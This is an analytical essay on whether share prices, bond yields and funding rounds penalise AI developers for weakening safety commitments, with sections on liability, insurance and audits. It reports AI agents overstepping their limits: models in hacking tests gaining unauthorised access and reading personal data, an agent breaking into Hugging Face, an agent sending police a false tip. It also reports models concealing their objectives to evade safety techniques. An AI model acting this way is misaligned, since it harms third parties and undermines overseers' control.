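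Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company promises to add safeguards, such as filters that block misuse or better protection against theft of the model, once a model crosses a threshold. Under the strictest frameworks, the company promises to stop training until the safeguards are ready. The company writes the framework, can change it, and largely judges its own compliance.

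### Three signs of retreat

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The argument for such a clause is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. But standards can still keep falling if each developer only has to be a little stricter than the worst.

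Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back any model it could not adequately safeguard, though they left some room to relax the requirements if another developer was pressing ahead. The new version dropped that commitment and separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

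In July 2026, a third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

A company that weakens a commitment may still test its models as carefully as before. But a commitment matters most when it becomes hard to keep. NASA's rule requiring a backup for the booster joint, for example, was easy to follow until a launch depended on waiving it.

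Neither company had visible trouble raising money afterwards. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion two weeks before it published its clause, and at $500 billion in a sale of employees' shares that October. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy. By the start of June the figure was about $965 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 for Potential 2026 IPO*.

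### Why private valuations are a poor test

A private company gets a new price only when it sells shares, which may happen two or three times a year, and that price also reflects whatever else has happened since the last sale. Anthropic's annualized revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. If the weaker policy had reduced the company's value by 5%, nobody could detect that loss within a rise in value of more than 150%.

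Anthropic's valuation rose about two and a half times while its revenue rose about five times, so investors were paying roughly half as much for each dollar of revenue. One could interpret that lower price as a penalty for the company's safety policy, or the higher valuation as a reward, but neither change is evidence that the policy affected the valuation.

The buyers in a private funding round are also a selected group. The company chooses whom to invite, and investors who dislike its safety policy stay away. A listed share's price, by contrast, reflects the views of sellers as well as buyers, including sceptics who sell short. Some private investors are suppliers or customers with other reasons to want a stake. Private investors' shares may also carry protections that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first, which makes the headline valuation too high.

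### What customers punished

Sales can be measured more often than funding rounds, and they show no sign of a boycott. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's above $40 billion. Most customers probably chose on quality and price, and few companies read their software suppliers' safety policies.

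The clearest penalty a customer imposed on Anthropic in 2026 was for keeping a restriction. In February, the month of the policy rewrite, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

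That dispute is an awkward example of a market penalty, because the customer was a government and the district court called its actions retaliation. The restriction also concerned how a buyer could use the models, not how to prevent accidents. The dispute still shows that a developer can lose a large customer by being stricter than the customer wants.

Commercial customers had a milder version of the same complaint. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some start-ups that use the models, because a slowdown could delay better products.

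Potential investors were watching market share. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra had taken about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading supplier to businesses. Within a week of Amodei's essay, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI, though it was still evaluating that model's safety. The investors in the report were also concerned about rising interest rates and cheaper open models that anyone can download and run, but none of them mentioned the February rewrite.

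On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it an unwise time to list.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic went public, so it had to describe its dangers to investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such filings had made mining companies' safety orders more prominent. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

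Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them. The models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's shareholders heard from the company itself that its safeguards might weaken, whereas BP's shareholders had to learn about that company's deteriorating refineries from an outside panel.

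The filing also described a near miss in which four Anthropic models, during tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This could reasonably reassure investors, but experiments on near misses suggest that people relax too much when an account stresses what went right.

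Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called its warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. Both can be right, since the warnings are extreme compared with other companies' filings but milder than what Amodei has said in public. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

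The risk that AI destroys humanity gives investors little reason to pay less for Anthropic than for other investments, although a risk of that size would ordinarily lower a share price substantially. In this extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, government bonds and shares in the most careful company would become as worthless as shares in Anthropic, so an investor could not avoid the loss by holding something else.

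Smaller catastrophes give investors a reason to discount a developer's shares, but only up to the value of the company. Insurers might normally charge for the risk of losses beyond that. Anthropic warned that a single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, developers will pay no premium that reflects the full danger, so their premiums won't rise when they become less careful.

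Shareholders can do little by voting either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. These arrangements protect managers from shareholder pressure to spend either less or more on safety.

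Investors can still sell their shares, and the share price matters to a company that needs money. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The share sale raised another $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The cash and proceeds cover less than a third of the commitments, so the company will depend on fast-growing revenue and perhaps on further investors.

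### The first days of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

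That rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the warnings. Companies and their banks often set an offer price low enough to produce a first-day gain, and investors had been able to read the prospectus for more than three weeks. The shares had no earlier market price, so nobody can measure how much the risk factors affected the price. The effect of revenue news could be roughly measured. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when third-quarter sales growth slowed.

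Investors' mood had changed by the second day. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's share price at about 40 times the past year's sales, a level that only very fast growth can justify. The table shows how much the shares moved in their first two weeks.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Wider market | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Nasdaq down 2.3% | First day of trading |
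| 20 November | Fell more than 10%, to around $86 | AI shares falling | No safety announcement |
| 27 November | Up 11.0% to about $92 | Nasdaq up 2.3% | First session after Thanksgiving |
| 30 November | Up 15.9% to $106.45 | Nasdaq up 1.45%, S&P 500 up 0.65% | Anthropic delayed its next model |
| 3 December | Reached $123.18 during the day | Some cybersecurity shares up | US agencies played down a threat to encryption |

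EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports the gain on 27 November. That gain implies that the shares closed at just under $83 on 25 November, slightly below the offer price.

### The delay of 30 November

On Monday 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Alignment here means how reliably a model follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9% (AP, 2026, *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks*).

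The market reaction looks like a reward for caution. The announcement was probably a surprise, because Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But an event study of that day is hard to do properly.

1. Anthropic had only five earlier daily returns instead of the usual 120 or so, so any figure for the shares' sensitivity to the market is a guess.
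2. If the shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq, the expected return was 1.45% and the abnormal return was 14.4%. If they normally move twice as much, the abnormal return was 13.0%.
3. On two of the five earlier days the shares moved by about 11%, which suggests daily noise of 6% or 7%.
4. With noise that high, and only five days from which to estimate it, a one-day move would have to exceed something like 15% to 19% to count as statistically significant.

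The rise falls just short. It was probably more than ordinary noise, but there was plenty of other news that could have caused it.

- AI shares rose generally. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained 7.35% after a broker praised its latest model, and that two data-storage companies gained more than 10%.
- Economic data were stronger than expected.
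- The shares were already recovering. They had gained 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, and buyers may have thought them cheap after their fall below the offer price.
- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.

The most serious rival explanation is a Reuters report, noted in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등* (Jeong, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24, that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply the same day, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. A new threat to encryption would bring these companies customers, while a six-week delay at Anthropic would not obviously help them. Investors who believed the report might also have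 thought more highly of Anthropic's technology.

Jeong mentions analysis that credits the safety measures with raising trust in the company, and also mentions bargain buying. The timing is consistent with both explanations. If investors had priced in the delay by the time the market opened, as they usually do with a simple announcement, something else caused the further rise of about 8% during the day.

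The size of the gain is another reason to doubt that lower risk explains it. Anthropic's market value rose by about $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion. Even if the delay had removed every danger to the company, investors would have had to put the chance of losing everything at about 14% beforehand for lower risk alone to justify the rise. Few people would claim that a six-week delay reduced risk by that much.

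The rise also doesn't prove that caution cost Anthropic nothing. If the delay pushed all of the company's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount at 10% a year, it would reduce the company's value by about 1.2%, or $14 billion. A loss of that size would not be discernible on a day when the shares gained 16%. The cost could be higher if customers left for a rival's better model during the delay, or close to zero if the company made up the time later.

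In the same announcement as the delay, Amodei asked lawmakers to require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Shareholders might have welcomed rules that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. They might also have taken the voluntary delay as a sign that the company was confident it was ahead.

This one event is modest evidence against the fear that investors would punish any delay severely, since a 10% loss would have been hard to miss even in that day's rally. It has too many possible explanations to show that investors reward caution. The shares kept rising that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), but the encryption story was still in the news. On 3 December US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate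 and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

### When AI systems visibly fail

Failures suit event studies better than changes of policy do, because a failure has a date and often involves a listed company. In the best-known case, in February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. The error hurt nobody, but shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell nearly 8% in a day. Microsoft had announced an AI-powered search engine the day before. Investors probably saw the error as a sign that Google was falling behind.

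A broader event study of 120 AI service failures found that accuracy failures cost companies the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. That order fits the pattern for industrial accidents and fraud. Customers who get wrong answers have a direct reason to go elsewhere, but many of the people harmed by an unfair system do not pay for it.

The ranking of failure types by size of loss is less certain than the finding that share prices fell. If the 120 failures were split evenly into four groups of 30, and the shares had daily noise of 2%, two groups' average losses over three days would have to differ by about 1.75 percentage points to be statistically significant. The average chemical-plant explosion lowered share prices by only 1.3% in total, so types next to each other in the ranking could easily swap places in another sample.

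Banks appear to have suffered much larger losses. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, compared with BP's 13% loss in the 21 trading days after the Macondo blowout.

The study covered only five companies, so one large loss could account for most of the average. A loss of 89% at one company and 4% at each of the other four would produce the same figure. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow. They present this as an effect of the incidents, but banks already in trouble may also manage new technology badly, and their shares may have been falling for other reasons. The rest of the industry lost only 0.13% over three days, so investors did not conclude that other banks'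 AI was dangerous.

### Which AI-risk news investors price

Event studies measure how investors react to one company's bad news. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used a four-step method to test whether news about AI risk in general affects the returns that investors demand.

1. Collect 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 and use software to sort them into recurring topics.
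2. Match the topics to seven kinds of risk in an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and measure each day's volume of news about each kind.
3. Estimate how strongly each company's shares move when there is unexpectedly much news of one kind.
4. Test whether the companies that respond most positively earn different returns, on average, from those that respond least positively.

A risk is "priced" if investors demand compensation for exposure to it. The measures, drawn from news, cover four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation was reliably priced. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, shares with the highest exposure to it returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those with the lowest, or about 6% to 7% a year. The result held in all 30 versions of one of the main tests.

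The "misinformation" label is misleading, because on the days with the most such news, Shen found that the articles were mainly about government policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders, and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets the measure as tracking how clear AI policy is. Companies that invest heavily do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding their shares.

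The result also held in the years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few investors were probably thinking about frontier developers' safety frameworks. It concerns listed American companies generally, and the news data end before Anthropic's rewrite and listing.

The study had no separate measure of failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to an industrial accident, so it could not test whether investors price them. A null result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because diversified investors who price a danger correctly still need no extra return for it if it affects one developer at a time.

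Shen suggests that such failures could become a risk to the whole economy once companies build highly capable systems into production and critical infrastructure. Diversification would then no longer protect investors from them, and investors could earn an extra return for bearing the risk. Until then, the AI-risk news that investors measurably price is mostly about what governments will do. Investors in offshore drilling and nuclear power also seem to have reacted largely to the prospect of new rules after another company's accident.

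## What the pattern predicts for AI developers

Share prices cannot yet show which of the three explanations fits AI developers. Anthropic's shares have traded for just over two weeks, OpenAI's are not publicly traded, and at Google and Meta frontier AI is one business among several. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and Anthropic's listing will allow some tests of them.

A hypothetical AI developer is worth $1.4 trillion, close to Anthropic's value at the start of December 2026. A large cyberattack by its models would do $200 billion of harm, and under present law the company would expect to pay $40 billion of that. The company then weakens its safeguards, which raises the yearly chance of such an attack from 1% to 3%.

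### A forecast from each explanation

If investors lack information, better disclosure will make share prices fall sooner. Once investors learn how far the safeguards have slipped, they should deduct the extra expected loss of $800 million a year, which over ten years is about 0.6% of the company's value. If share prices repeatedly stayed the same after new, specific and credible bad news about safeguards, that would be evidence against this explanation. Collecting enough cases will be hard. If a developer's shares move by 6% on an ordinary day, as Anthropic's did at first, a researcher would need about 860 disclosures for an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.6%.

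If investors already price erosion correctly, share prices will respond to a change in what the company must pay but not to a repetition of known facts. Suppose a new law made the developer pay the full $200 billion. Its expected bill would rise from $1.2 billion to $6 billion a year, lowering its value by about 3.4%. A rival of the same size that had kept the yearly chance of an accident at 1% would lose only 1.1%. If such a law passed unexpectedly and the developer's shares fell no further than the rival's, that would be evidence against this explanation. So would a fall in share prices after a regulator merely repeated known facts, as seems to have happened at American mines.

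If investors give little weight to the erosion of safety practice, or reward it, even a clear warning will not lower an AI developer's share price until something visible happens. The shares will hold steady or rise while the company cuts back on safety work, then fall by far more than the expected legal costs once somebody is hurt. A harmless near miss that lowered the share price by about as much as the added danger justified would be evidence against this view.

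OpenAI had a near miss of that kind in July 2026. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and into several other services. The known theft, of answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless. OpenAI did not realize its agent was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Because OpenAI had no listed shares, nobody can measure how investors judged the news.

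Governments did respond to near misses. In October Anthropic revealed that an internal agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The agent left some of the fields blank, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all known incidents of this sort immediately and to help the affected organizations. If near misses lead to new rules, investors who ignore the danger may still mark shares down because of the rules. A fall in share prices after a near miss would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that investors judge safety well.

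### How far the industrial comparison holds

AI developers publish changes to their safety frameworks, whereas almost nobody outside NASA and its contractors knew about Thiokol's O-rings. Investors could read OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as soon as they came out. But nobody has measured how much either change alters the chance of an accident.

The effect of dropping a promise to stop depends on three probabilities: that a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, that the company would have kept its promise, and that carrying on leads to disaster. The table multiplies these together for two invented sets of guesses and assumes that a disaster would cost shareholders $700 billion.

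| Yearly estimate | Worried investor | Relaxed investor |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready | 20% | 5% |
| The company would have kept its promise to stop | 50% | 20% |
| Carrying on leads to disaster | 5% | 1% |
| Added chance of disaster from dropping the promise | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Justified fall in the share price, over ten years | 2.5% | 0.05% |

The answers differ by a factor of fifty, and no data exist to choose between them, so almost any small market reaction to a weakened safety commitment is consistent with correct pricing.

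There has been no AI catastrophe to help investors narrow their estimates of the risk. If six developers had each run powerful models for three years without one, that would rule out only yearly chances above about 15% per developer, at 95% confidence. Even this overstates what investors can learn, because next year's models will differ from last year's. Kahn cites an Axios report that top AI executives and researchers consider a major incident inevitable. If they expect one soon, the implied risk is well above the small chances that would make stable share prices reasonable.

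It may also be harder to tell who is responsible. Investors singled out Thiokol within hours of the Challenger explosion, while OpenAI took nearly a week to recognize the work of its own agent. An attack might involve models from several developers, a stolen copy of a model, or a customer who had switched off the safeguards. Investors who can't tell whose model was at fault will probably mark down the whole industry, as they did with nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. Each developer would then have less reason to be careful.

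An AI developer loses more from delay than most refineries do. A refinery that shuts a unit for repairs loses a few weeks of output but can still sell petrol afterwards, whereas an AI developer that waits may lose its customers to a better model. Boeing faced a similar risk when it designed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, so on this point its history is a better guide than BP's.

When an AI developer harms its own customers, its reputational penalty should be larger than BP's, because a business whose data an agent leaks or deletes can move to a rival, often without much trouble. If the agent harms third parties, the penalty should be small, as it was for polluters. The Hugging Face break-in makes this distinction less clear, because businesses let similar agents into their own systems. A customer who did not care about Hugging Face might still wonder what the agent would do in its own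 systems.

### Writers who apply the industrial cases to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies using AI are repeating the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA (quoted in Willison, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, 2025). Language models are unreliable, especially under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and because "it worked last time," companies become less careful or stop having a person check.

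The parallel is good, but the cases differ in two ways. NASA had a written standard that allowed no damage to the O-rings, and its managers departed from it step by step. Many companies that use AI agents never had a written rule, so an outsider has less to compare their practice with. A period without incidents is also even weaker evidence of safety when the danger comes from an attacker, because a criminal who has found a weakness can wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

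Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes real economic harm that makes headlines. Investors' neglect of eroding safety practice would lead us to expect a similar delay. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since politicians began to care after incidents that did little damage.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared AI developers to Boeing in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), published in the week that Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud. The group accepts that AI executives probably mean what they say about safety, but argues that when a launch date is close they are tempted to take a shortcut once, and the shortcut can become a habit. It quotes a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It also points out that aviation has binding safety law,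 whereas the American government relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

In aviation, Boeing worked under binding law, but its own employees did much of the checking that the law required. The case supports the claim that commercial pressure can weaken safety practice, but it doesn't show that passing a law is enough to prevent this.

Developers can also fairly reply that they have made costly choices for safety that nobody forced on them. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and earlier in the year it lost government business because it refused to lift a restriction on how its models could be used. OpenAI put off its stock market listing, citing concerns about AI safety. BP, by comparison, raised its refinery spending after 15 people died at Texas City.

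These choices are evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. They are weaker evidence about the future, since each depended on the judgement of the people in charge. Anthropic's earlier promise to hold back unsafe models was also voluntary, and the company withdrew it when it decided it no longer made sense.

### Harm that no share price can reflect

If a developer worth $1.4 trillion did $10 trillion of harm, its shareholders could lose at most 14% of that amount. This is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale. Even if investors read and believed every safety report and priced the shares perfectly, the price would still leave out most of the danger.

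Human extinction is a stranger case because nobody would be left to collect on a bet that it would happen, such as a short sale of AI shares. The risk would not show up in relative share prices either, because extinction would make all shares worthless together.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn above inflation, might reflect people's expectations about AI. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Either belief reduces the supply of savings, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

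In a simple version of the standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + expected growth in consumption

With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone came to believe in a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would rise to 8%. If they instead expected growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define a successful transformation, it would rise to 31%.

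Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real interest rates, using data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and inflation forecasts for 89. The data come from ordinary times, so they can't show how savers would behave if they feared extinction.

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in January 2023, they put the American ten-year real rate at 1.6% and concluded that markets were not expecting either outcome within 30 to 50 years. In their view, either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

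Real rates have risen since then. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) put the ten-year rate at around 2.9% in early October. On a naive reading of the formula, the rise of 1.3 percentage points could equally mean an extra 1.3% yearly chance of extinction or 1.3 points of extra growth, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

The recent rise in long-term yields could also have little to do with either expected AI growth or fear of AI. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity, so expected AI growth accounts for roughly a seventh of the rise. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice the total for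 2025. Heavy borrowing pushes rates up whether or not anyone fears AI. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) notes that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November, although one week is weak evidence for ruling AI out.

### Do interest rates react to AI news?

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) ran a more systematic test, following US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if new models made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

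In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall would match a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, which could be extinction or limitless plenty. A slightly lower forecast of ordinary growth would also explain it. They list other explanations that require neither change. For example, AI profits may go to wealthy people who save much of them, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

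Thirty windows of 30 trading days add up to more than the three-year period, so many overlap. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for this, and the falls in bond yields survive most of their checks. The result is decent evidence that investors pay attention to AI progress, but poor evidence about how dangerous they think it is. It also complicates attempts to infer extinction risk from bond yields, because greater fear of extinction should raise yields, not lower them.

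A more basic objection is that nobody earns much by correcting an interest rate that ignores extinction. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by Chow and colleagues, pointed out that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Someone who knew could spend more and save less, but millions of other savers would have to do the same before rates moved. A trader could profit by betting that rates will rise, but only if enough other people changed their minds well before the catastrophe.

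Even an interest rate that reflected all relevant information would do little to deter the erosion of safety practice. Because the rate applies to the whole economy, it would rise as much for a bakery or a careful AI developer as for a careless developer.

### Strict liability

Kahn illustrates strict liability with the owner of a tiger, who in many places is responsible for anyone it hurts, regardless of precautions. Porcaro argues that American courts could treat advanced AI like other ultrahazardous activities, because some of its risk remains however careful the developer is. Strict liability for AI is meant to shift risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue, according to The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026).

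Suppose the invented developer could bring the yearly chance of a major attack back from 3% to 1% by spending $2 billion a year. Under present law, that would save its shareholders an expected $0.8 billion a year, which is less than it costs. If the company had to pay the full $200 billion, the expected saving would be $4 billion a year, which is more than it costs. Investors who price risk correctly should then object when a manager cuts the safety budget, years before any attack.

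That works only if investors or managers take the risk of a rare loss seriously. If they neglect dangers that have not yet caused harm, a larger bill in the distant future will not change their behaviour much.

Strict liability also relieves victims only of having to prove carelessness. They still have to prove whose model did the damage, which may be harder. And a company worth $1.4 trillion could not pay that much in damages, because most of its value is expected future profit, much of which would vanish after a disaster.

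Kahn mentions further drawbacks of strict liability. It could discourage developers from releasing models that anyone can download, presumably because they cannot control or recall the copies. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for harm a customer causes with its model may prefer to do the work itself and keep the profit.

Courts have begun to hold AI companies responsible for more ordinary harms. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), in June 2026 a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Google's own product had plainly produced the text, whereas a cyberattack that passed through several companies' systems would be much harder to trace.

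American senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Managers would not have to pay a bankrupt company's debts, but they could be held criminally liable if prosecutors could show that they were personally to blame.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports liability, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he objects to people who use it as an argument against regulation. The industrial record supports him. Liability cost BP tens of billions of dollars after Macondo, but the prospect of it had not prevented the blowout.

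### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would turn a rare loss into a yearly cost. If the hypothetical developer had to insure the full $200 billion, a fair premium would rise from $2 billion to $6 billion a year as its safeguards weakened. The extra $4 billion would appear in the next accounts, where even investors who looked only at profits would see it. This makes insurance the most promising answer to investor neglect, at least in principle.

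In practice, the insurer would have to notice that the chance had risen from 1% to 3%, and nobody knows how to measure that. Insurers usually set premiums from past claims. They can diversify the risk of fires and car crashes, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic incident.

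A government could require less cover. For $10 billion of cover, the fair premium would rise from $100 million to $300 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue would hardly notice. The insurer might still help by requiring inspections. But as Shavell pointed out about other industries, insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. They could confirm that a developer had installed a monitoring system, but would struggle to tell whether its staff acted on the alarms.

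Insurers can grow complacent as well. After several years without a claim, one may cut its price to win business, and the others will have to follow or lose customers.

### Outside audits

Audits are the only one of these measures with a deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

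If investors mainly lack information, an auditor with good access could supply it. A developer's own framework describes what the company intends to do, while an auditor could find out whether staff ran the promised tests and what happened when a model failed one. Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's break-in before OpenAI did, which suggests that developers would learn from an audit too.

The agreement is weak in several ways. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the underlying accord nonbinding. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the findings. A company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to soften criticism.

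Better access and full publication might still not move share prices. BP appointed the Baker panel itself, and investors hardly reacted to its blunt findings. An expert monitor later reported good progress at BP's refineries, a few months before inspectors found hundreds of violations at one of them. A favourable audit can make matters worse if investors take it as proof of safety.

The form of the report may matter as much as its content. An annual audit would resemble the regular tables of mine violations, which had no detectable effect on share prices. If developers had to tell investors within days of failing a specific safety test, those disclosures would be more like the urgent notices about dangerous mines, although share prices fell by only about 0.4% on average after one of those notices.
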